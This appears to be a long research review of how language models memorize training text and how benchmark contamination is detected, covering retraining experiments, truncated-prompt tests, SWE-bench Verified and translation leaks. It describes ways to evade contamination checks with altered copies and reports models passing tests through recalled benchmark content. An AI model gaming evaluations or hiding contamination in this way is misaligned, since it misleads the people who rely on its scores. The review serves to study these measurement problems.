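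Some of the strings labelled predictable also can't be worked out from context. One is web page code that loads a JavaScript file and includes a long cryptographic hash used to check the file. Both models completed it perfectly. Like the order reference, a hash is unpredictable, so both models must have trained on pages that contained it. The second model's success shows that the string is not specific to Pythia's dataset, but it doesn't show that Pythia produced the string without memorizing it.

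### Deleting texts and training again

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, carried out the experiment on a much larger scale, removing every text that a model could complete:

1. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the cases where greedy decoding produced the next 25 exactly. For a model with 1.6 billion parameters, there were 151,598 of these 50-token sequences.
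3. They deleted the sequences wherever they occurred in the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences, or roughly 60,000. The share was similar for models with 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

In this version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues deleted a stretch of text only if all 50 tokens matched one of the sequences. They also tried stricter filters, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared a shorter run of consecutive tokens with a sequence. The strictest filter required a shared run of only five tokens, and it reduced the share of sequences the model still completed to about 1%.

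Exact matching removed only 0.05% of the training data, but the five-token rule removed 31%, because many unrelated documents share five tokens in a row. The last model therefore also had much less text to learn from, which may account for some of the fall.

Selection may have lowered both figures. The researchers chose these sequences because one model completed them, and a second model would probably miss some even if it trained on the same data. This may account for some of the 60% that disappeared after exact deletion. Training a second model on the full data would show how many.

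### What the retrained models still completed

After exact deletion, much of what remained was standard text with small variations. One example asks about the origin and crest of the Irish McSweeney family, and another asks the same about the English Ragsdale family. Others are study-guide citations, library notices and a widely copied definition of dyslexia. A model trained on hundreds of family-crest pages can copy the surname from the prompt and fill in the rest of the standard text.

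The researchers searched the original training data for close variants of a few randomly chosen sequences. They found near-copies of every one, and the filter had missed them all. A single different token is enough for a near-copy to get past a rule that requires 50 matching tokens.

As the filters became stricter, the remaining sequences were increasingly patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. GPT-2 XL, which was trained on different data, and a new model trained on separate web pages both completed a larger share of them. Gemini 1.5 Pro also classified more of them as pattern continuations. Liu and colleagues found no case where a model composed a distinctive passage without either a pattern to follow or similar text to learn from.

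### The replication on OLMo 2

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the exact-deletion test while retraining a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens. They chose 1,000 sequences that a checkpoint of the original model had completed. They then replaced every training sequence that contained an exact copy of one of these with other text, and checked that the other experiments in the same training run had not reintroduced any of the 1,000.

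The new model completed even more of the deleted sequences than Liu and colleagues had found. The paper's main text gives the share as 74.4%, while its supplement says only that it is above 60%. A high rate is not surprising with so many near-copies available, since many of the memorized documents were software licences and other boilerplate, including genealogy pages that differ mainly in the surname. The training set was also about six times larger, so it may have contained more variants of each text.

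Bordt and Pawelczyk's replication confirmed that a model trained without exact copies of a text can often still write it. They did not use the stricter filters, so the replication doesn't test whether near-copies explain this.

### Had the models really not seen the text?

One could reply that the models had seen the text, though not in exactly the same form, and Liu and colleagues largely accept this. They describe many of the remaining sequences as members of the training set under another definition, and present their result as a problem for definitions based on matching runs of tokens. Under the definition in the first section, which counts near-copies as members, most of the 40% would probably still be members.

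Ghosh and colleagues instead interpret the finding as evidence that a model can produce an unseen string by understanding the language. That explanation fits the Roman numerals but fits the dyslexia definition poorly, because a model that learns the definition from a page with a different heading has still memorized its wording.

The near-copy explanation is well supported, but not for every sequence. The researchers searched for variants of only a few sequences, and the filters didn't cleanly separate near-copies from patterns. A better test would delete near-copies by overall similarity, keep unrelated documents, and compare the result with a second run on the full data.

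Changing the length of the matching run wouldn't solve the problem, because a long run misses near-copies and a short one flags every document that shares a stock phrase as a copy. Developers' own contamination checks have the same problem. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. Even if such a check finds no overlap, the model may still have had access to the content.

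The researchers also showed how someone could deliberately evade these checks. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, for example by replacing half of the tokens at random. After fine-tuning on the altered copies of one text, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce the original word for word. Training on short fragments padded with random tokens mostly failed. Making such copies requires the original, so its wording still reached the model through the training data, even though no long run of it appeared there.

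If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that nobody could predict, its training data almost certainly contained that passage or something very close to it. Nothing in these experiments suggests otherwise. But extraction is weak evidence of where the model got the text, as with Phi 4 and the Coates essays. A model that outputs a newspaper's article may have learned it from other sites that copied it.

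Retraining without the newspaper's copies, but with all the others, could answer that question. If the article was widely copied, the output might not change at all. That would be a correct answer about the newspaper's copies, but the model could still have memorized the article.

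## Did the model recall the answer or work it out?

Suppose a model's training data contained the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", and the model later gives the correct answer, 24. It could have reached that answer in several ways:

- It stored the answer and repeated it.
- It stored a method: factorize 360 into 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent and multiply the results (4 × 3 × 2).
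- It solved the problem afresh, for example by listing the divisors.
- It did some of each, such as recalling half of a published solution and working out the rest.

Comparing seen questions with held-out ones shows how much training on the questions helped on average, but not how the model reached any one answer. Retraining the model without a given question is rarely possible, so researchers alter the question, or the way they ask it, and see how the answer changes.

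### Recalling a method

A model can benefit from contamination without having seen the question it is answering. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model trained on three school mathematics questions with one trained on 10,000. The first model may have to work out the answer to another question of the same kind, while the second may only need to apply a familiar pattern.

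It is hard to say whether the second model is doing something wrong, since people also solve the divisor question with a method they have learned. We can detect a recalled method by changing the problem so that the method no longer fits. If we ask how many divisors of 360 are perfect squares, the old method still gives 24, but the answer is 4. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made both simple and hard changes to 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Every model did worse on the hard versions, and many of the errors came from applying a memorized technique without checking whether it still suited the problem. The kind of error is more informative than the drop alone, which would be weak evidence because the new problems may simply be harder.

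Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging a model's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. This helps locate mistakes, but a model can recall the steps too. Schaeffer and colleagues trained contaminated models that wrote out full solutions to problems but could not solve the same problems once the wording changed. *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025) treats it as an open question whether recall depends mainly on the final answer or on the text of the reasoning.

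AI systems have also solved previously open mathematical problems, and they could not have recalled those solutions. This does not show whether a model recalled or worked out its answer to a given benchmark question.

### Hiding the end of the problem

A partial-prompt test gives the model only the beginning of a problem. If the missing part contains information needed for the solution, the model can't work out the answer from the prompt alone. A model that restores the missing words and then gives the right answer was probably trained on that problem.

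Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran this test on Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and on Meta's Llama 3.1. They cut each problem at 40%, 60% or 80% of its length and let the model continue by greedy decoding. They then took two measurements:

- completion rate: the share of problems for which the model writes the missing text exactly
- answer accuracy: the share for which its continuation contains the correct final answer

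One problem from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued with the original wording, "it true that 2^24 is a perfect nth power?", and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question.

The table shows the results when the models were given the first 60% of each problem. AIME, the American competition from the earlier section, has 30 problems a year. The version of LiveMathBench used here has 100 problems and was released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

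| Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: restored | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: answered | Llama 3.1 8B: restored | Llama 3.1 8B: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

The two AIME rows are a good matched comparison because the competition keeps its style from year to year. Qwen restored six problems from 2024 and none from 2025. If both years were equally easy to restore, all six would come from 2024 only about 1% of the time. Chance isn't a plausible explanation for the 273 problems Qwen restored from MATH-500.

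The answer column is harder to interpret. Llama's 2.4% is a poor baseline because this version of Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, answered only 1.6% of MATH-500 correctly even when it saw the whole problem. The instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. It scored 43.6% on whole problems and 15.0% when it saw only the first 60% of each problem, so it kept about a third of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on whole problems and kept about three quarters of its accuracy when the ending was missing.

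Qwen answered only 7% of LiveMathBench problems correctly even with the full text, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Completion rate is the better measure here because it doesn't depend on whether the model can solve the problems.

### Restoring a problem and then solving it

A model that fills in the missing part of a problem from memory can then solve it in the ordinary way, because the restored words become part of the text it is continuing. Passing the test is therefore much better evidence that the model has seen the question than that it has memorized the answer.

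Qwen's answer accuracy was 53.6%, which suggests that it did more than restore problems and then solve them. If it had restored 54.6% of the problems, solved those at its usual rate of 72.2%, and got nothing else right, its accuracy would have been 39%. Recalled answers could explain the difference, but Qwen could also have solved problems that it restored almost exactly, or tended to restore the easier ones.

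On AIME 2024, Qwen answered four of the 30 problems correctly whether it saw 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of each problem's text. A model that was working out the answers should do worse when most of the text is missing. The pattern therefore fits recall better than problem-solving, though four correct answers are too few to support a strong conclusion.

Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen's correct continuations contained coherent solutions, and sometimes valid Python code that had not been run. They suggest that the training data included web pages showing benchmark problems alongside worked solutions. If so, the model could have learned the question, the method and the answer from one page.

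### Arithmetic that nobody had written down

Wu and colleagues began with a puzzling result from other researchers, who had found that reinforcement learning raised Qwen's scores on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random. In this stage of training, a model produces answers and the rewarded ones are made more likely. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so they should not teach the model mathematics.

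Qwen might be so good at mathematics that almost any further training brings out its ability, or it might have memorized the benchmarks, so that training only made it easier to retrieve the solutions. To test which explanation was right, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One five-step example has the answer 8586.00036544592. The program created 1,000 problems of each length after Qwen2.5's release, so the model could not have memorized their answers.

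With the usual chat formatting, Qwen's performance fell gradually as the number of steps increased, which is what we would expect from a model that calculates and makes occasional mistakes. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 5-step and 10-step problems, correct rewards steadily improved its performance. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly ruined performance.

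Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this but doesn't rule out mathematical strength, because MATH-500 and the generated problems also differ in other ways. MATH-500 consists of varied problems written in words, and answers earned either full reward or none. The generated problems require long decimal calculations, and close answers earned partial credit.

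The researchers attribute most of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500 to the model adapting to the format. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the chat formatting and 72.2% without it. The restored problems are stronger evidence of contamination than the reward experiments.

### How much of the problem to hide

Sometimes the end of a problem is easy to guess. If a test shows the first six words of "How many positive divisors does 360 have?", the only word left is "have", which any competent model would supply. If it shows only the first four, the model must also produce the number 360, which is much harder without having seen the question.

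Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this misleads researchers. The study tested seven open models on MATH-500 and on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so a model that restores one must have predicted it. Three of the models may have seen the 2025 problems. The table gives the share of problems restored exactly:

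| Share of the problem shown | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500 | Olmo 3 7B Instruct on MATH-500 | All seven models on recent AIME problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 60% | 8.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| 80% | 25.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% |

Given the first 80% of each problem, Olmo 3 restored about a tenth of MATH-500, but this is not evidence of memorization because it also restored 11.7% of the recent AIME problems. Many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to restore. On the 2026 problems alone, the false-positive rate was still 6.2%, and every model restored at least one.

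Wu and colleagues' own results show the same effect. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored five of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 and Llama restored three. Wu and colleagues' main result used 60%, where Anand found no false positives for exact matches in 420 attempts, so this criticism does not undermine it.

Looser scoring produces more false positives. Many researchers use ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. When a problem counted as restored at a ROUGE-L of 0.75 or higher, the false-positive rate was 2.1% with 60% of the text shown and 13.1% with 80% shown.

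The number of missing words matters as well as their share of the problem. With 60% of each problem shown and the looser rule applied, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct restored 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words missing, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Anand suggests hiding at least 15 words and showing no more than 60% of the problem.

Stock phrases such as "Express your answer as a common fraction" explained only about a fifth of the restored problems. More often, the ending followed from the problem itself, for example because it named a quantity the opening had already defined. Anand therefore compared each model with models from other families on the same problem, and counted a restored problem only if the other models had mostly failed to restore it. With 60% of each problem shown, this cut the share of problems counted as restored from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct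 and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3.

The comparison uses the other families as reference models, so it can also remove real memorization if their developers trained on the same web pages. The reference models for Qwen2.5 included others descended from the Qwen family, so 11.4% may be too low.

### Memorized problems that the test misses

The test can also fail to detect exposure. DeepSeek made one of the seven models, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further on a larger model's output. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored 54.6% of MATH-500, but R1-Distill-Qwen-7B restored only 2.6% under the same rule and with the same share of text.

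The descendant must have inherited whatever its parent learned, but further training may have erased the exact wording, made the model less likely to continue a problem statement, or both. Anand says the result is consistent with a false negative but doesn't prove one. To settle the question, we would need to know whether the descendant still benefits from having seen the problems.

In a second check, Anand searched the training data of Olmo 3's predecessor, OLMo 2, for a run of 15 words from the middle of each MATH-500 problem and found it for 183 of the 346 problems that were long enough. Olmo 3 was no more likely to restore these 183 problems than the rest of the 346. However, Olmo 3's developers had removed benchmark problems from some of its training data, so it may never have seen many of the 183.

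### Changing a number

Changing a number in a problem helps distinguish recall from calculation. If replacing 360 with 400 changes the correct answer from 24 to 15, a model that repeats the stored answer will still output 24. A wrong answer could have many causes, but 24 suggests that the model memorized the original problem.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models repeat the original answer to a school mathematics problem after one of its numbers is changed. The study used three models descended from Qwen2.5 and problems in 11 languages, keeping only those that a model could answer in at least one of ten attempts without writing any reasoning. In English, the models gave the original answer to 27% to 32% of the changed problems when they answered immediately, and to 16% to 25% when they could reason first.

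These figures are upper limits on memorization. About 10% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged, as replacing 360 with 480 would, since both have 24 divisors. A model with ten attempts may also guess the old answer by luck if it is a small whole number. Running the edited problems on a model that had never seen the originals would show how often the old answer appears without memory. Even so, the figures fell when the models could reason, which suggests that the models sometimes replace a recalled answer with a calculated one, so both routes may be available for the same problem.

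Most studies that change the numbers in a problem measure only whether accuracy falls, which is much harder to interpret. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers change the problem's mathematical constraints. The arithmetic can get harder even if the number of steps stays the same.

Comparing a model's accuracy on original and altered problems can be misleading. *GSM-Symbolic* created 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems and took lower accuracy on the variants as a sign that models don't truly reason. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* found that the variants contained systematically larger numbers than the originals. When tested individually, only 8 of 20 models showed a significant change in accuracy, and for four of those the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers.

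The remaining models seemed to have different weaknesses. For Phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program and a computer did the arithmetic. For Gemma 2B, it disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities separately, which suggests that the model had not been tracking them correctly. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the researchers found no explanation other than learned patterns. These diagnoses are tentative, because a drop that loses statistical significance under a new prompt may still exist.

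A stronger model may show almost no drop. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 1.3 percentage points on GSM-Symbolic variants when it reasoned in ordinary language. Like the small gaps of strong models on GSM1k, this result shows that the model can solve new problems, but it doesn't rule out stored answers to the old ones.

*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on GSM8K+, which keeps each GSM8K word problem but redefines addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, the prompt might state that a + b now means 2a + 3b. This makes the memorized answer wrong, but it also makes the problem much stranger. Four small models averaged 17% when given two worked examples and required to write their solutions in an unusual format. A low score could mean that a model relies on recall, or only that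 it struggles to follow new rules.

### Changing the wording

Rewording a problem keeps the correct answer the same. A model that needs the exact words to retrieve an answer should fail on a paraphrase. But a model can also recognize a familiar problem in new words, as we saw when Opoku and Banahene's fine-tuned models kept most of their gains on rewordings.

Failure on a reworded problem is ambiguous too. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) made 677 pairs of GSM8K problems by changing the characters' names or rewriting "$5" as "5 dollars", and counted the cases where a model solved the original but not the variant. The paper treats these failures as a sign of fragile reasoning, but someone looking for contamination could take them as a sign of memorization. It would help to count the reverse cases as well, because a model that solves only the variant as often as it solves only the original is probably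 just inconsistent.

The way problems are chosen can also cause a drop in accuracy. In the paraphrase test by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the models solved between 70% and 86% of reworded English problems when answering immediately. The researchers had kept only problems that the models had already solved, so accuracy on the original wording was 100% by selection. Some of the drop could therefore have occurred without rewording. For example, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, and the same chance in another ten. Testing the original problems a second time would show how much of the drop came from rewording.

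### Removing the right option

Multiple-choice tests allow a simpler change. *None of the Others* (2025) replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. If the options for the divisor question were 18, 24, 30 and 36, this would replace 24. A model that had only learned to associate the question with "24" could no longer choose it, but a model that could solve the problem should still reject the other three.

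This test is good at detecting a model that has stored only a loose association between the question and the answer's wording. It misses a model that has stored the letter of the right option, because the replacement keeps the same letter. It is also less good at detecting a model that has stored the answer itself. If the stored answer is 24 and 24 is not among the options, the model can choose "None of the other answers" without calculating anything.

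The new version is also harder in a way unrelated to memorization. A model can choose the best of four options by comparing them, but to reject three it needs confidence that each is wrong. The paper also notes that "none of the others" is common in real tests but usually wrong. A model that has learned this pattern could score below chance on questions it has never seen. Format can matter even when a model has certainly trained on the questions, as the WinoGrande results from Hubble showed.

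### Adding another example

CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context) keeps the question the same and changes the text before it. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, start from the idea that an example from an unfamiliar dataset helps a model predict the next one, because it shows the style and format. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, so the example adds little and may disrupt its recall of the exact text.

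The method has four steps:

1. Compute the average log probability per token of an item from the dataset.
2. Put another item from the same dataset in front of it and compute the average again, for the original item only.
3. Subtract the first average from the second.
4. Repeat for every item, and report the share for which the difference is negative.

If the extra example makes 30 of 200 questions less predictable, the score is 15%. The method requires token probabilities but not the answers to the questions.

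Zawalski and colleagues tested whether CoDeC could tell datasets that models had trained on from datasets they had not seen. CoDeC reached an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 75.7% for plain loss. However, the unseen datasets were newer and included benchmarks, news and websites, while the seen ones were parts of large training collections. An extra example may help more with a uniform set of questions than with a varied collection of documents, whether or not the model has seen either. The researchers found that variety affected the scores but did not fully explain them.

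The fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because it compares scores for the same dataset before and after training. CoDeC scores rose above 90% for every dataset tested. But after fine-tuning on questions from MMLU, scores were also high for MMLU questions the model had not trained on. CoDeC therefore detects familiarity with a kind of text, but it can't show that a model has seen a particular question, let alone recalled its answer.

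Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and note that unseen datasets can reach 60%. Senatorov and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% on MATH and 28.2% on GSM8K, while an older model whose training data predates both benchmarks scored 14.9% and 1.3%. They conclude that much of MATH's test set can be solved by recall. The comparison with the older model is some evidence of exposure, but a score of 45.9% doesn't mean the model can recall 45.9% of the answers, or any of them.

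The results also show how sensitive the method is to format. GSM8K+ contains the same word problems as GSM8K, with the new definitions of arithmetic added. Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1% on GSM8K and 0% on GSM8K+, though it had not forgotten the word problems. An extra example probably helped because it introduced the unfamiliar definitions and format, and this benefit hid any effect of having seen the problems before.

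### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of whether models could fix real software. It has 500 tasks, each based on a reported problem in one of 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that the model doesn't have access to.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark: models had seen some of the tasks and fixes in training, and many of the tests were faulty. These problems affect scores differently, so the evidence for each needs to be kept separate.

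OpenAI checked whether three models had seen the tasks in training by having GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns, with different prompts. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash returned the description and the exact fix, including line numbers. A model can't work these out from a number, so this is strong evidence that it had seen the task. GPT-5.2 reproduced another fix after a hint, but the hint described the problem, and part of the short fix was an obvious response to it.

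Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. The fix deleted these lines, so they were in the project's public code before then. Quoting them shows that the model had memorized the old code, but is weaker evidence that it had seen the fix.

GPT-5 had the correct fixes while asking questions, so it could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the examples show that exposure occurred but not how much it raised any score.

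The evidence of faulty tests comes from a separate audit, in which at least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82. Some tests required a particular function name that the task never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't ask for. OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks.

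Faulty tests lower a model's score by rejecting correct fixes, and exposure to the tasks in training can raise it. These effects also interact, because a model that has memorized the original fix may reproduce a name that a faulty test requires but the task doesn't state. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added around Django 4.1.

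This is good evidence that information from training helped the model pass. But the parameter also appears in Django's public release notes, so the model may have recalled a fact about the software without having memorized the fix. It still had to write working code, so even in this case the answer seems to combine recall with problem-solving.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer signs of exposure and no case where a model reproduced a complete fix word for word. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

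## What does a negative result show?

OpenAI did not get any model to produce a complete SWE-bench Pro fix. This is only weak evidence that the models had memorized none of the fixes, because a test can miss text that a model has memorized.

Suppose a model has memorized the order reference from the first section, the random string of twenty characters. A tester could miss it in several ways:

- The prompt leaves out the words that came before the string in training.
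- The model gets nineteen characters right, but the scoring rule requires all twenty.
- The model learned the string in a different form, for example with a hyphen after every four characters.
- Later training has taught the model to refuse requests for order references.

### Prompts that miss

As described above, longer prefixes raise extraction rates, and the Hubble models could not produce a person's identifier from the name alone. Extraction also depends on the prefix's position in the training text. Models train on text in windows of a fixed length, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that prefixes from the start of a window triggered the strongest recall. It tested Llama models of three sizes on passages they had been trained on 128 times. When the prefix began 64 or 128 tokens into the window, every model needed a longer prefix before it recalled much.

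When prefixes began at the start of a training window, the two smaller models did worse as the prefix grew, the opposite of the usual pattern. Outsiders rarely know where a developer's training windows began, so they may get a low score on a text the model can reproduce.

### A few wrong tokens

Greedy decoding departs from the true text at the first token that the model doesn't rank first. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count how many such tokens a suffix contains. In their illustration, Alice's nine-digit identity number is 123 456 789, and a model given "Alice's ID is" outputs nine zeros. This looks like a complete failure, even though the model ranks the correct next digit first at seven of the nine positions when it is given the true preceding digits. Near-verbatim scoring wouldn't reveal this, because the generated text never returns to the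 true number.

In their experiments with ten-token suffixes, about 90% of training sequences had at least one such token, and the true token was often among the model's top five or ten predictions. The 90% is not an estimate of hidden memory, because it includes suffixes that the model barely learned and because a model ranks many common words first even in text it has never seen. Running the same count on unseen text would give a baseline.

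### Text without probabilities

Counting near misses requires token probabilities. If a provider returns only text, a tester can see that the model didn't choose the true token, but not whether that token ranked second or ten-thousandth. The tester also can't use loss-based measures, which detected memorization in Hubble at fewer copies than exact matching required.

If a model never produces a suffix in n independent samples, we can be 95% confident that the suffix's probability is below about 3/n. After a thousand failures, this bound is about 0.3%, which helps predict what users will see under the same sampling settings.

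A negative result from sampling is much less useful for measuring how much a model has stored. Someone with access only to sampled text would have missed most of what Llama 3.1 70B had memorized of *The Da Vinci Code*, even with 100,000 attempts per passage.

### Near-copies that add up

Testers sometimes search the training data for a text and find few or no exact copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-copies ("fuzzy duplicates") add to a model's memory of a text. They generated 100-token passages and tossed a coin to decide whether to plant each one, along with altered copies, in the data for further training. They then measured how well membership inference identified the planted passages and calculated how many exact copies would give the same AUC.

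| Change to each copy | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.83 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

The first two rows cover four models and the last two cover GPT-Neo 1.3B. By these figures, ten copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced add about as much as six exact copies.

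Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. Paraphrases that kept more four-token runs from the original contributed more. Copies with 15 random replacements, which badly distorted the meaning, contributed 0.43, more than any paraphrase. Wei and colleagues similarly found that models came to prefer the exact sentence they had trained on to a paraphrase of it.

The experiment shows how near-copies strengthen memorization, but it can't show whether near-copies alone can cause it, because every planted passage also had one exact copy. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning on altered copies, described earlier, suggests that they can.

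Near-copies are common in at least some real data. Shilov and colleagues searched 5% of SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies, and estimated that each had another 4,000 or so near-copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Many came from templates, such as encyclopedia articles about French communes. Removing repeated runs of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies per passage within 20 edits. The researchers don't expect a randomly chosen passage to have nearly as many.

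### The plot without the words

A model can also reproduce a story's events and characters in new words. In *CopyBench*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) gave models the opening of a story based on an event from one of 118 novels and asked them to write an original story. They counted how often the result shared more than five events or more than three characters with the novel. In a separate test on 16 books, they checked for near-exact copying of the next 50 words.

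| Model | Near-exact copying | Event copying | Character copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3 70B with an output filter | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The filter rejects any token that would complete a copied run of words. It nearly eliminated literal copying but had almost no effect on the other two measures. Instruction tuning lowered all three measures for this model but increased event copying in some others.

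Event copying is weaker evidence than literal copying that a model memorized a particular book. The researchers took the events from published study guides, and a model could have learned the plot from the same guides or from reviews. Some events may also follow naturally from the opening, so the rates need to be compared with rates for novels the models never saw. Human annotators also agreed with only 68% of the events that the automatic checker marked as present.

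*Anchored Decoding* (2026) notes that event overlap is usually not a copyright concern for news, since the events are factual. For the same reason, event overlap in news is weak evidence about whether a model memorized a particular article.

*Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) scores plot, theme and characters separately. On English classics, three models generally reproduced the theme well, the plot moderately and the characters poorly. The paper interprets this as a sign that a model was trained on text about a story but didn't memorize the story itself. A model can also train on a story and retain too little of it to retell. Near-zero plot overlap on Urdu stories therefore doesn't confirm that the Urdu canon is absent from the models' training data, although the paper takes it as confirmation.

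### Questions leaked in translation

An Arabic translation of an English test question shares almost no tokens with the original, so a check for matching text will miss it. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on English training questions plus none, some or all of the MMLU test questions in Arabic. They then tested the models in English:

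| Model | No Arabic test questions | All Arabic test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Some of the gain may come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on Arabic versions of unrelated questions would show how much.

Min-K%++ gave AUCs between 0.33 and 0.44 on the English questions, which Abbas and colleagues treat as no sign of contamination. But a useless detector should score close to 0.5, so values this low suggest that the seen and unseen questions differed in some other way. They ran the detector only on the contaminated models. Running it on the clean models too would have shown whether the Arabic questions changed anything.

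One proposed test is to ask each question in English, Arabic and French and count how often the three answers agree. When half of the Arabic questions were included in training, agreement rose from 9% to 80% for Qwen and from 18% to 53% for Llama. It changed only modestly for Mistral, the model whose score had risen most, so this test can also miss contamination.

### Refusals and filters

A developer can stop a model from reciting a text without removing the text from the model. Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *CopyShield*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on five old novels until it had memorized them, then compared several defences. One used a classifier that checks the model's internal state before the model answers and substitutes a fixed refusal if it detects a request for the protected text. With this defence, the system reproduced 3% of a passage on average, down from 26%, although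 the model's parameters were unchanged.

With the same defence, only one of 200 questions about the plots produced an answer that closely resembled the book. But the system refused 84% of them, so only about 32 gave any information about what the model would have written.

Evaluations should count refusals separately from wrong continuations, because a high refusal rate isn't evidence that the model has forgotten anything, even if it is what the developer wants. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) points out that some copyright benchmarks measure responses such as refusals instead of reproduction itself.

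### Contamination hidden by reinforcement learning

Ordinary training can also weaken the signs of contamination unintentionally. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, studied models that write out long solutions before answering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on clean data and a random half of the questions from each of six benchmarks, with solutions from a stronger model. They then trained it briefly on other questions with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

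The researchers ran ten detectors before and after this stage. Outsiders wouldn't have the solutions used in training, so the detectors scored eight answers the model wrote to each question.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of plain loss | 0.755 | 0.613 |
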